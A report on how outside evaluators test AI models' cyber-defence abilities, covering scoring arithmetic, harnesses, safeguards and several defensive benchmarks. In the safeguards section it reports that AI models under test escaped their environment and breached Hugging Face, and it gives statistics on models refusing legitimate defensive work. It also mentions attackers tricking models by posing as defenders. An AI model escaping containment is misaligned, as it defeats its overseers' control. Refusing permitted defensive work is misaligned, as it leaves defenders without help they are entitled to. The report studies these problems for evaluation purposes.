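# Independent testing of how well AI models defend computer systems

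## What a defensive evaluation measures, and why outsiders are asked to run one

A defensive evaluation tests how well an AI model prevents, finds, investigates or repairs security problems in computer systems. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write prose and code and, with suitable software, run commands on a computer. Organisations use them to look for flaws in code, search logs for signs of a break-in and help with the clean-up afterwards. An offensive evaluation instead measures how well a model breaks into systems or exploits flaws, usually to judge how much harm it could do if misused.

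Offensive and defensive skills overlap, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges. Someone who can find a flaw in a login page can fix it or exploit it. But much defensive work has no counterpart in an attack.

### One incident, from flaw to repair

A parcel company's customers and staff sign in through a web portal. The login code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. If someone submits an empty password, the code skips the password check. A programmer reviewed that code in March and missed the flaw.

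In June an intruder finds the flaw and uses it to sign in as a depot manager without a password. The intruder then comes across a file server's password in an old configuration file, connects to that server at 02:14 and copies out the customer database. Security people call this exploiting the flaw.

All of it leaves traces. The portal logs the sign-in, the file server logs a connection from a machine that has never connected to it, and the firewall logs a very large transfer. Records that computers and networks produce about their own activity are called telemetry. Here, the three relevant records are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of others.

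The company's detection software has a rule about large transfers at night, so it raises an alert. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst there has to work out whether the transfer is a theft or just the nightly backup moved to a different hour. Sorting alerts in this way is called triage. Without the rule, the company would have depended on threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for an intruder without an alert to start from.

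The analyst concludes that the theft is real, and incident response begins, which means working out what the intruder did, removing the intruder and restoring the system. Staff trace the connection from the file server back to the portal, and from there to the odd sign-in. They lock the manager's account, change the server's password and look for any way back in that the intruder may have left. Meanwhile a programmer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The patch has to reject empty passwords and still let the real depot managers sign in.

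A company could hand any of these jobs to a model, but skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. A model that would have caught the flaw in March might be useless with the alert in June. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by the institutions that advise the US government on science, counts monitoring systems, validating alerts, coordinating responses across teams, taking remedial action and maintaining software all as defensive work. Any single score for "defence" therefore covers a selection of these tasks, and the first thing to find out is which ones were tested.

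### Task, environment and grader

Every security test has three parts. The task is the job, including its inputs and criteria for success. The environment is the copy of the code, store of logs or simulated network where the model works, along with any tools it may use. The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether the answer is correct by comparing it with the ground truth, the known correct answer.

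*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a hypothetical test built on almost the same flaw as the parcel company's. The model must fix a login that lets users in when the password field is empty. One grader runs the code to check that the login rejects both an empty password and a missing one. Another scans the code for errors and insecure patterns. A third checks that the security log recorded the blocked sign-in, and a second model scores the quality of the code against written criteria. The example is meant to show the full range of graders available. According to the guide, most real coding tests use only tests of the running code and a model that scores quality.

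The same guide separates the transcript (the full record of what the model wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). A repair should be judged by the outcome, because a model can write that it has repaired the login when the portal still admits people without a password.

Some defensive work produces results that a program can't check as easily, such as an analyst's written account of how the intruder moved from the portal to the file server. Anthropic's engineers describe the choice of grader as a trade-off. Checks written in code are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their verdicts vary and they need calibration against people. Human experts judge best but are slow and expensive.

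### Precision, recall and the false-alarm problem

A patch can simply pass or fail. A search through telemetry produces a list of suspicious records, and such a list can be wrong in two ways, by leaving out malicious records and by including harmless ones. Evaluators use three ratios to keep the errors apart:

- precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)
- recall = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + missed malicious records)
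- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless records

Precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the detector reports. Suppose that 100 of the parcel company's 100,000 log records are malicious, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would report 95 malicious records and 999 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 9%.

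| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious records | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless records | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All records | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detector raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are true. Its precision is 95 ÷ 1,094, or about 9%. At five minutes an alarm, an analyst would need about 91 hours to review them all, most of it spent on false alarms.

The harmless records outnumber the malicious ones by 999 to one, so false alarms on even 1% of them far outnumber the correct alarms. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 malicious records at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be true at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

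The composition of the test set matters just as much. On 100,000 records of which 10,000 are malicious, the same detector raises 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, a precision of 91%. An evaluator who includes this many attacks, perhaps only to save time, will publish a precision ten times higher than a SOC would see. Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. It is about 99% in the first example, where a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.9%.

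A test of detection needs plenty of harmless material, in roughly realistic proportions. Anthropic's guide recommends more generally testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not. False alarms matter more in defence than in attack, where a failed attempt often has little consequence.

### A model alone and a model in a harness

An evaluator can test a model on its own by pasting twenty log lines into a prompt and asking it to pick out the suspicious ones. To search 100,000 records, the model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. The harness passes the model's search commands to the log store, returns the results, records what the model has already looked at, and stops the work when the money or time runs out. A test with a harness therefore measures how well the model and the harness perform together.

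The harness can account for a surprisingly large share of the score. The clearest figures, collected in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, come from attack tests on models that have since been overtaken. In CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in real web applications, GPT-4o scored 13% with a harness in which a supervisor directed specialised teams, and 2.5% with a simpler one that issued commands step by step. In MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a critical asset in 3 networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 with a new one called Incalmo. Incalmo let the model plan in broad steps, such as "scan" or "move to another machine", and left the exact commands to specialised helper programs. When researchers removed the broad steps, success fell to zero.

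The same people built MHBench and Incalmo, which is a reason for some caution about the size of that gap. Still, an evaluator who had used only the older harness would have concluded that the model could barely attack a network. A low score on a defensive test may likewise reflect a poor log-search tool rather than a weak model.

The budget also matters, because a model's answers vary between attempts and a larger budget allows more of them. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports results on CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws with a limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% at least once when given 30 attempts per task, at a cost of about $45.

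The relevant figure depends on the job. If a model succeeds in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time. For a code review before release, the chance of at least one success is the useful figure, provided that somebody can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. For a SOC that relies on a model to sort every alert, the chance of succeeding every time is closer to what matters.

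### Tests by the developer, the customer and the third party

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency, sorts testers by their relation to the product. The first party is the supplier or manufacturer, the second is the purchaser or user, and the third is independent of both and has no interest in transactions between them. Government has a separate role where regulation is involved. NIST's glossary entry *third party testing* adds that a third-party tester took no part in designing the product and does not intend to use it.

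A third-party evaluator of an AI model is an organization that tests the model but is neither its developer nor a buyer or seller of the product under test. A security company that builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify when it tests that product, even if it did not help train the model.

Anthropic's 2025 post contains examples of most of these arrangements. In one experiment, its researchers had Claude write patches and then grade them against patches by human programmers. Claude judged 15% of its patches equivalent, though the researchers noted that a flaw often has several valid repairs, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct. This is purely first-party testing, since the developer's own model both wrote and graded the patches. The post also quotes an executive of HackerOne, a company that handles reports of software flaws, who credited Claude with cutting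 the average intake time of HackerOne's security agents by 44% and improving their accuracy by 25%. HackerOne is a second party when it assesses Claude, because it is Anthropic's customer, but a first party when it assesses the agents, because it sells them. The quotation includes no sample size or definition of accuracy.

CyberGym falls in between, since outside researchers wrote the test and Anthropic ran it. Anthropic values such tests because they show that it is not "simply teaching to our own tests". They remove one source of bias, but the developer still chooses the harness, the budget and which results to publish.

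An independent test can still be a poor one. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, NIST's primer on the subject, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) say that the value of a result depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, and on whether the standard fits the purpose. In their example, a safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but ignores the heating element does not establish that the pot is safe. Similarly, if an impartial body tests a model only on multiple-choice questions about malware, the result does not show a buyer how the model will handle alerts. Carnahan and Phelps also separate testing from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements, so a benchmark score, which is a test result, does not certify a model.

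### Where the demand came from

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (April 2025), Potter, Guo and colleagues concluded that AI's capabilities and uses in attack had moved ahead of those in defence. They drew on benchmarks, published research, their own experiments and a survey of experts.

Anthropic made its request for outside evaluations in October of that year. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 with particular attention to finding flaws, patching them and probing simulated networks for weaknesses, but it conceded that real defensive work is more complicated than its evaluations could capture. It encouraged others to try models in SOC automation, analysis of centrally collected security logs, secure network engineering and active defence. It also wrote, "We would like to see and use more evaluations for defensive capabilities", as part of a growing third-party ecosystem.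 Anthropic has a commercial interest in this request because it sells models that such tests would assess. By making it, Anthropic also admitted that its own evidence left most of a SOC's work unmeasured.

Buyers and governments have their own reasons to ask for outside tests. OpenAI says its goal is for its models to bring "significant advantages for defenders", a claim an outsider could check. Cybersecurity Dive reported on an expert survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in which more than eight in ten respondents thought AI "very likely" to improve every defensive task they were asked about. The survey collected expectations rather than test results, and the same report included a warning that a government without its own benchmarks must take claims about capability on faith.

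The National Academies described the gap most broadly in a 2026 consultation, which says that no widely accepted frameworks exist for evaluating how effectively AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those capabilities change. It says this makes it harder for policymakers and practitioners to judge their response. The document disclaims formal findings and recommendations, so this is expert judgement, although people sometimes cite it as a finding. Many tests exist, but there is no agreement on what to measure and how. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opened for comment in January 2026, likewise described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". It addresses third-party evaluators as well as developers and the organisations that deploy models.

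New tests have followed, more of them for attack than for defence. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described offensive benchmarks from the testing lab Irregular and the companies Wiz and Vals AI. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), based on a research workshop that April, still listed frameworks that cover both attack and defence as future work. In September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a defensive index, which Daws covered in *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (2026). Attack tests have become more demanding but still don't measure any defender. In the UK AI Security Institute's latest one, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December, two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network that had automated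 protection but no SOC and no incident response.

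## How tests of defence differ from tests of attack

Tests of defence differ from tests of attack in what proves success, which mistake does the most harm, whether the model's safeguards are on, and how much of the test is safe to publish. An evaluator therefore can't turn a good attack test into a defence test just by swapping the sides. All four differences have exceptions, and the last one is smaller than it looks.

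### Proof of success

A program can check whether an attack succeeded. In Irregular's attack test *FrontierCyber*, models must attack real phones, databases and online services to reach a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular hides a secret value where only a successful attacker could read it, so a model that returns the value has broken in, whatever route it took.

Prevention leaves no such event. If a model reviews the parcel company's login code and the company then goes a year without a break-in, the model may have caught every flaw, or nobody may have tried the portal. To find out, an evaluator has to supply the attacks. Even if a defence stops 30 attacks out of 30, its true failure rate could still be up to 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 out of 300, the limit is about 1%. This calculation treats the attacks as independent random draws from those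 that the defence will meet in use. That assumption favours the defence, because real attackers search for an attack that works.

Much defensive work doesn't have this problem. An evaluator can check a repair by running the old attack against the new code. In a test based on a recorded intrusion, the evaluator already knows which records the intruder produced. The problem is worst for prevention and for claims of completeness, such as when a responder says that no intruder is left in the network.

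Failed attacks are hard to interpret too. Irregular plants no flaws in its targets, so a model that finds nothing may have missed a way in, or there may have been none. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty of each challenge beforehand, from things like the programming language and how thoroughly people have already searched the code, and then compares the estimates with what models achieve across the whole set. In tests of both attack and defence, a positive result, such as a captured secret or a correctly identified intruder, is stronger evidence than a negative one, such as a failed break-in or a year without incidents. This is a bigger problem for defence because a year without incidents is what defenders are trying to achieve.

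### Which mistake does the most harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how developers usually decide what an attack test should look for. They begin with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and work out where an attacker would need a model's help. They then set thresholds for what a model can do. The most common are that it could greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out a whole attack without human help. Underestimating a model is the dangerous error, because a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

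Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is an attack test built around whole campaigns. Irregular says that tests of isolated skills "underestimate operational risk", but its argument better supports the view that they overestimate it. It observes that models often do well on separate steps and then fail to combine them, so testing the steps separately would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The dangerous error in a defence test is to overestimate the model. If a model catches 95% of intrusions in a test but only 60% in real use, a parcel company may take its analysts off the night shift and not discover the next theft until customers report it.

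An evaluator testing a model's ability to attack has good reason to use the best available harness, a generous budget and many attempts, and to count a task as solved if any attempt works. An evaluator testing its ability to defend should use the harness and budget that a security operations centre (SOC) would have in practice, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The opposite errors also do harm. A test that underrates a model's defensive skill can deprive a short-staffed SOC of a useful tool. A test that overrates its attacking skill can lead the developer to restrict the model for everyone, including defenders. The Forum says developers must weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage these risks, and a deliberately pessimistic defence score would distort that judgement. A defence test should aim to estimate performance in ordinary use accurately and state the uncertainty.

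### The arithmetic of repetition

People often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If each try has a 70% chance of success, an attacker with five tries succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time, while a defender who must handle all five cases correctly does so only 17% of the time.

The usual reply is that an intrusion takes several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them without being noticed. The parcel company's intruder had to sign in, read a configuration file, connect to the file server and copy the database. If an intrusion takes ten steps, a defender with only a 20% chance of noticing each step will notice at least one of them 89% of the time.

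| | Calculation | Independent tries | One outcome decides every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, 70% per try, needs one success in five | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 99.8% | 70% |
| Defender, 70% per case, needs all five | 0.7⁵ | 17% | 70% |
| Defender, 20% per step, needs to notice one in ten | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% | 20% |

The headline figures all assume that tries are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. This assumption is often false. A model that misreads one type of log will probably misread it every time. If the file server's logs never reach the SOC, the defender will miss everything the intruder does on that server. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the tries all succeed or fail together. The attacker's advantage then disappears, but so does most of the defender's benefit from having ten chances. An evaluator can roughly estimate where a model falls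 between independence and this extreme by running many related cases and reporting how often the failures coincide.

The reply also leaves out timing. If an intruder steals the database at the third step, the relevant figure is the 49% chance of noticing something by then. A detector sensitive enough to catch a fifth of an intruder's steps will also raise false alarms, and defenders can miss the real ones among them.

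The attacker's advantage from having five tries comes partly from the design of the test. The evaluator resets the system after a failed attempt, so the attacker loses only computing time. In a real network, a failed attempt can lock an account or alert an analyst. Irregular lists a requirement to avoid setting off alerts as a possible future addition to FrontierCyber, but attack tests don't yet commonly include such a requirement.

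### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that a developer puts on a model to prevent misuse. Attack evaluators often switch them off, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) ran an attack test without its production classifiers, the programs that normally block high-risk requests, to estimate the models' "maximal cyber capabilities". Most defenders, however, get a model with its safeguards on.

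Both conditions played a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models in OpenAI's test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators then ran into the safeguards on other models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose models had attacked it. According to the disclosure, a language model that sorts the company's telemetry had helped to flag the intrusion. Responders then wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and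 run), on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the company's credentials on Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that had failed it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

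It is less clear how much harm blocking the requests did. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. The first-hand accounts therefore show that safeguards kept the responders from using their first choice of tool, but not that the breach lasted longer as a result.

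Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because its business is hosting open models. It concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. It added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

A later case was similar. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean broadcaster's summary of reporting by Axios, describes a breach at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding tool. OpenCode's co-creator said that leading models helped with the investigation at first but then began to refuse, reportedly when the work turned to code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders a less restricted model.

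Two incidents can't show how often this happens. For a rate, the best evidence is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study by the security team at Scale Labs, which does AI research and evaluation. The researchers analysed requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, gives the overall result: of 2,390 interactions, all of them defensive, 12.2% ended in an outright refusal. The rate varied greatly with the task:

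| Task | Refused outright |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests. This may explain why Hugging Face had trouble with log analysis and the students did not. Campbell notes that the students' log requests contained little attack-like language, whereas Hugging Face's log consisted largely of attack commands. An evaluator who tests log analysis only on logs with little such content could miss the problem.

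The researchers also found that students who stated their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, met more refusals. Stating it may not have caused the refusals, however. The students were trying to win a competition rather than test the effect of wording, and they may have mentioned their authorisation mostly when a request already looked suspicious.

Developers have a reason to distrust claims that a request is for defensive work. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a wire report from the week after the disclosure, notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work. A filter that accepted anyone's word would stop very few attackers. One analyst quoted in the wire report proposed controlling who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards. Vetted-access programmes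 do roughly this, but they help only defenders who are approved before an incident or can get approved during it.

An evaluator testing defence should therefore use the same access that the defender will have. A result obtained with safeguards off is closer to an upper limit. If a model refuses 18.9% of incidents and handles 80% of the rest, it handles about 65% overall. The evaluator should report refusals separately from wrong answers, because a SOC can have a second model ready for refusals but may not notice a wrong answer. Bianco similarly advises organisations to monitor refusal rates and plan a fallback.

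A model's name alone doesn't identify what the evaluator tested. CNA reported in July that Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity queries to an older model. A buyer who relied on an unrestricted test of Fable 5 could have received the older model's answers instead.

### What is safe to publish

Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private to avoid contamination, which occurs when test material is in a model's training data or within the model's reach during the test. FrontierCyber has an additional, more serious reason for secrecy: a successful run can produce a working attack on software that people use, and the record of the run then contains instructions for the attack. Irregular is reporting its early findings to the affected vendors so they can fix the flaws.

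Both attack and defence tests need to keep their answers secret. The need is arguably greater for defence tests, because a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is, and overestimating a model is the more dangerous error in defence. The risk of publishing a harmful method applies mostly to attack tests, since the log of an old break-in, even with a list of the malicious records, contains little that is new to an attacker. But real telemetry also contains passwords, staff names and customer records, and a detailed list of the intrusions that a popular SOC model misses would be very useful to an intruder.

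### SOC-bench and FrontierCyber compared

Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose a test that starts from the defender's side. Their SOC-bench follows the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The AI system has to:

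- detect the attack early;
- work out which files the attackers have encrypted;
- establish whether data has left the network, when and how much;
- identify the attackers and their methods from the traces;
- recommend ways to contain the attack.

This is a conceptual design, so its value for now lies in the five principles behind it.

SOC-bench models a security operations centre (SOC) as it works today, except that humans only supervise. The attack must have really happened, the data must come from sources that SOCs commonly have, and the AI system gets no information that human responders would have lacked. FrontierCyber is realistic in a different way, using current software and devices that keep their normal defences. Using a past attack gives SOC-bench a known answer, but a famous attack brings a risk of contamination, because models have probably been trained on a good deal of text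 about Colonial Pipeline. Irregular tries to avoid that risk by using open challenges with no published solution, but then has to guess how difficult they are.

SOC-bench gives the system no hints about how the five tasks depend on one another, and FrontierCyber likewise gives a model no hints about where to look for a flaw.

Cai and colleagues also argue that an AI system need not work the way human analysts do, so their graders score only the outcome. FrontierCyber also judges complete success by outcome alone, but for incomplete runs its graders also study how the model approached the task and give credit for progress, such as finding a real flaw.

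Another principle of SOC-bench is that a SOC works with poor information. Some alerts are false, some arrive late and some never come, and useful data may be missing. Complaints from staff who can't open their files arrive after the telemetry. This bad evidence is the main source of difficulty in SOC-bench, whereas FrontierCyber is difficult mainly because of strong defences.

The remaining principle is that the test should not depend on current AI techniques, so that it will still suit later systems. Irregular's targets change as vendors update their software and hidden flaws become public. It therefore dates each version of FrontierCyber and compares only models that it tested on the same version at the same time. The attack in SOC-bench stays fixed, which should make scores from different years easier to compare, although later models will have had more opportunity to learn about the attack.

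The scoring is the clearest sign that SOC-bench is a defence test. A hidden value is very hard to guess, but a yes-or-no answer about whether a file is encrypted is easy to guess, so SOC-bench scores the evidence as well as the answer. In the early-detection task, the system reports every 30 minutes. A correct conclusion earns three points with solid evidence, two with thin evidence, and none if it is unjustified. In the file task, the system loses one point for a claim that is wrong or lacks evidence, and two points for contradicting itself or for justifying a claim with evidence that only appeared later. FrontierCyber doesn't need such penalties, because a model that breaks in has succeeded even if it tried ten useless routes first.

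SOC-bench is lenient in places where a defender would want it to be strict. In the file task, wrong claims can lose a system at most 20% of the marks for that part, although there is a separate penalty for making too many claims. In the data-theft task, a list of the machines involved can contain up to three errors and still get full marks. If the thieves used two machines, a system could name both and add three that were not involved without losing marks. A company that acted on that list might disconnect three healthy machines during a crisis.

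SOC-bench's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It covers only the duration of a single ransomware incident, so it can't show how many false alarms a system would raise in an ordinary week. One incident on one network is also weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' expectation that a system that does very well on SOC-bench should also do very well in real operations.

### Finding a flaw serves both sides

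Attack and defence are hardest to separate in the discovery of vulnerabilities, because both sides can use the same finding, so classifications differ. Cai and colleagues classify tests of vulnerability discovery as attack tests, along with the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in open-source code. They classify tests of writing patches as defence tests. The Frontier Model Forum counts faster discovery and patching among the benefits of AI for security, but also reports that nearly every developer treats the discovery of previously unknown flaws as a major warning sign. FrontierCyber is designed as an attack test, but the vendors that receive its findings can use them to make their products safer.

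Attackers and defenders have different work to do after finding a flaw. An attacker has to turn it into access. Irregular points out that this can fail even when the flaw is real, because the faulty code may not run in the deployed system, or an outsider's input may never reach it. A defender has to explain the flaw, repair it without breaking anything and get the repair to every affected machine. An intruder may need only one usable flaw, while a defender wants to find nearly all flaws without overwhelming the programmers with false reports. A discovery score is some evidence of ability at both attack and defence, but a test that stops at discovery leaves out most of the defender's work.

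Some attack thresholds depend on how fast defenders are. The Forum lists one from Meta that concerns a model that can find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Evaluators can't tell from an attack test alone whether a model has crossed that threshold. They also need to know how quickly defenders, with whatever models they have, can find and repair the same flaws.

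## Question sets built from malware reports, threat intelligence and logs

The simplest way to test a model on defensive work is to give it evidence from an attack and ask questions whose answers the evaluator already knows. Evaluators collect real material, such as a malware report or the logs of a staged intrusion, and write questions with fixed answers, often with a language model's help. Security experts check the questions, and a program or a second model scores the tested model's answers.

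These sets are useful because a question based on specific evidence, such as what a particular program did to a particular machine, is harder to answer from memory. Quizzes on general security knowledge hardly separate models any more. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 95.0% on one such quiz and the much newer GPT-5 scores 97.5%.

### Questions about a report

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) built *CyberSOCEval*, a two-part question set, at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. For the first part, they took common malware that targets businesses running Windows, including ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable security software. They ran each sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which processes a program starts, which files it writes and which servers it contacts. A Llama model, instructed to act as a veteran security operations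 center (SOC) analyst, wrote multiple-choice questions about each sandbox report. Another model removed invalid questions, and security experts checked all the rest, editing them where necessary, which left 609 questions.

Most of these questions have more than one correct option, and a model scores only if it selects all the correct options and no others. Random guessing would score between 0.6% and 4.3%, depending on the guessing strategy. A model that judged each of nine options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 39% of the questions completely right.

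A more lenient measure is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the key by the number that appear in either. If the key is A, C and D and the model picks A and C, it gets two thirds instead of zero. The choice of measure can change how capable a model looks. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that CyberPal-2.0-4B, a small security model, got 19.39% of the questions in CyberSOCEval's second part exactly right but had a Jaccard score of 51.85%.

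The second part covers threat intelligence, which means published analyses of attackers and their methods. It has 588 questions on 45 reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies. The model is given the pages as images and has to infer what the report doesn't state outright, such as which industries an attacker is likely to target.

Deason and colleagues tested 2025 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The models got 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions exactly right. Their threat-intelligence scores were 5 to 10 points higher when they received the reports as text. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, but they gained much less from this than they do in mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that developers hadn't trained these models to reason about security evidence. The study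 left every model's thinking level at its default, so it doesn't show whether more thinking time would have helped.

Cyber Security News reported the original range of malware scores as 15–28%. Microsoft's security evaluation group then found a bug in the test's code, and the November 2025 revision raised both ends of the range by 6 to 8 points. That increase is more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

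*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper by the security company Alias Robotics about its own models, gives more recent scores on the malware part. On 478 of the 609 questions, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 20.3% exactly right, and the company's largest model, with 800 billion, got 29.7%. Size helped, but a specialised model from October 2026 still scored within the 2025 range. The figures come from a vendor, cover only some of the questions and leave out the leading general-purpose models of 2026, so they aren't evidence that progress has stalled.

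In a side experiment, Deason and colleagues cut the sandbox reports down to selected fields and found that scores barely changed. The fields they kept include the sandbox's verdict on the file, the name of the malware family and a list of known attack techniques the sandbox had recognised. A model taking this test therefore doesn't have to decide whether the file is malicious, which is often the first thing an analyst needs to know.

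### Questions that require a search

CyberSOCEval gives the model the evidence along with the question. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft and Pennsylvania State University, requires the model to search for it. The team staged eight attacks, all modelled on real ones, in the cloud systems of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used for product demonstrations. The resulting database has 57 tables of sign-ins, emails, network connections, alerts and other records.

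To generate questions, they drew a graph for each attack. The graph has two kinds of points: alerts, and the things that alerts mention, such as accounts, machines, files and network addresses. A line joins each alert to everything it mentions, so two alerts that mention the same account are connected through that account. A program then:

1. picks two alerts, one as the start and one as the end;
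2. takes up to two items attached to the first alert, as far as possible from the second, to serve as background;
3. takes one item attached to the second alert, as far as possible from the first, to serve as the answer;
4. has a language model turn all this into a question, and uses the shortest path through the graph as a worked solution.

This produced 7,542 questions, of which the researchers set aside 589 for testing. In 459 of the test questions, the answer is attached to the starting alert or to one that shares an item with it, so most of the trails are short. Questions with longer trails weren't reliably harder, perhaps because the logs contain shortcuts that the graph doesn't show.

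The model receives a question and access to the database, but no description of the tables. It writes queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, then reads the results and tries again. It scores zero if it doesn't submit an answer within 25 turns.

A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns partial credit for each intermediate finding on the solution path that it mentions. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on, with each worth 40% of the next. A wrong answer that mentions the last two findings therefore gets 0.56. A model that averages 0.6 solved at most 60% of the questions, and probably fewer.

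Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o, released 18 months before Opus 4.5, scored 0.293. All the models tested were released in 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how fast scores were rising than of what current models can do.

Reasoning models did comparatively well here, unlike in CyberSOCEval. With five turns, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 0.07, roughly the same as GPT-4o. With 25 turns, it reached 0.37, while GPT-4o levelled off at about 0.3. The two sets differ in too many ways to compare directly, but extended reasoning may help more with planning a search than with picking options from a list.

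GPT-4o also served as the grader, because models often wrapped a correct answer in a sentence that simple text matching would have rejected. The researchers checked 163 of its gradings by hand, 132 of them with a submitted answer, and disagreed with none. If those 132 were a random sample, the error rate is below about 2.2% at the 95% confidence level. But the grading rule, like the one for SOC-bench's data-theft task, doesn't penalize extra wrong answers, so a model that names two accounts gets full marks if one is right. Wu and colleagues consulted security experts, who thought that narrowing the search to two accounts was useful enough.

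The researchers also varied what was in the database, using GPT-4o with a limit of 15 turns:

| Records available | Logs of one attack | Full 44 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did best when it had no raw logs. The questions come from the alert tables, so the other tables mostly hindered it. The score depends heavily on how well a model navigates alerts that Microsoft's detection tools had already raised. Searching 44 days of logs instead of the logs from a single attack made surprisingly little difference, and Wu and colleagues think this is because the questions tend to mention the time.

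### What one correct answer proves

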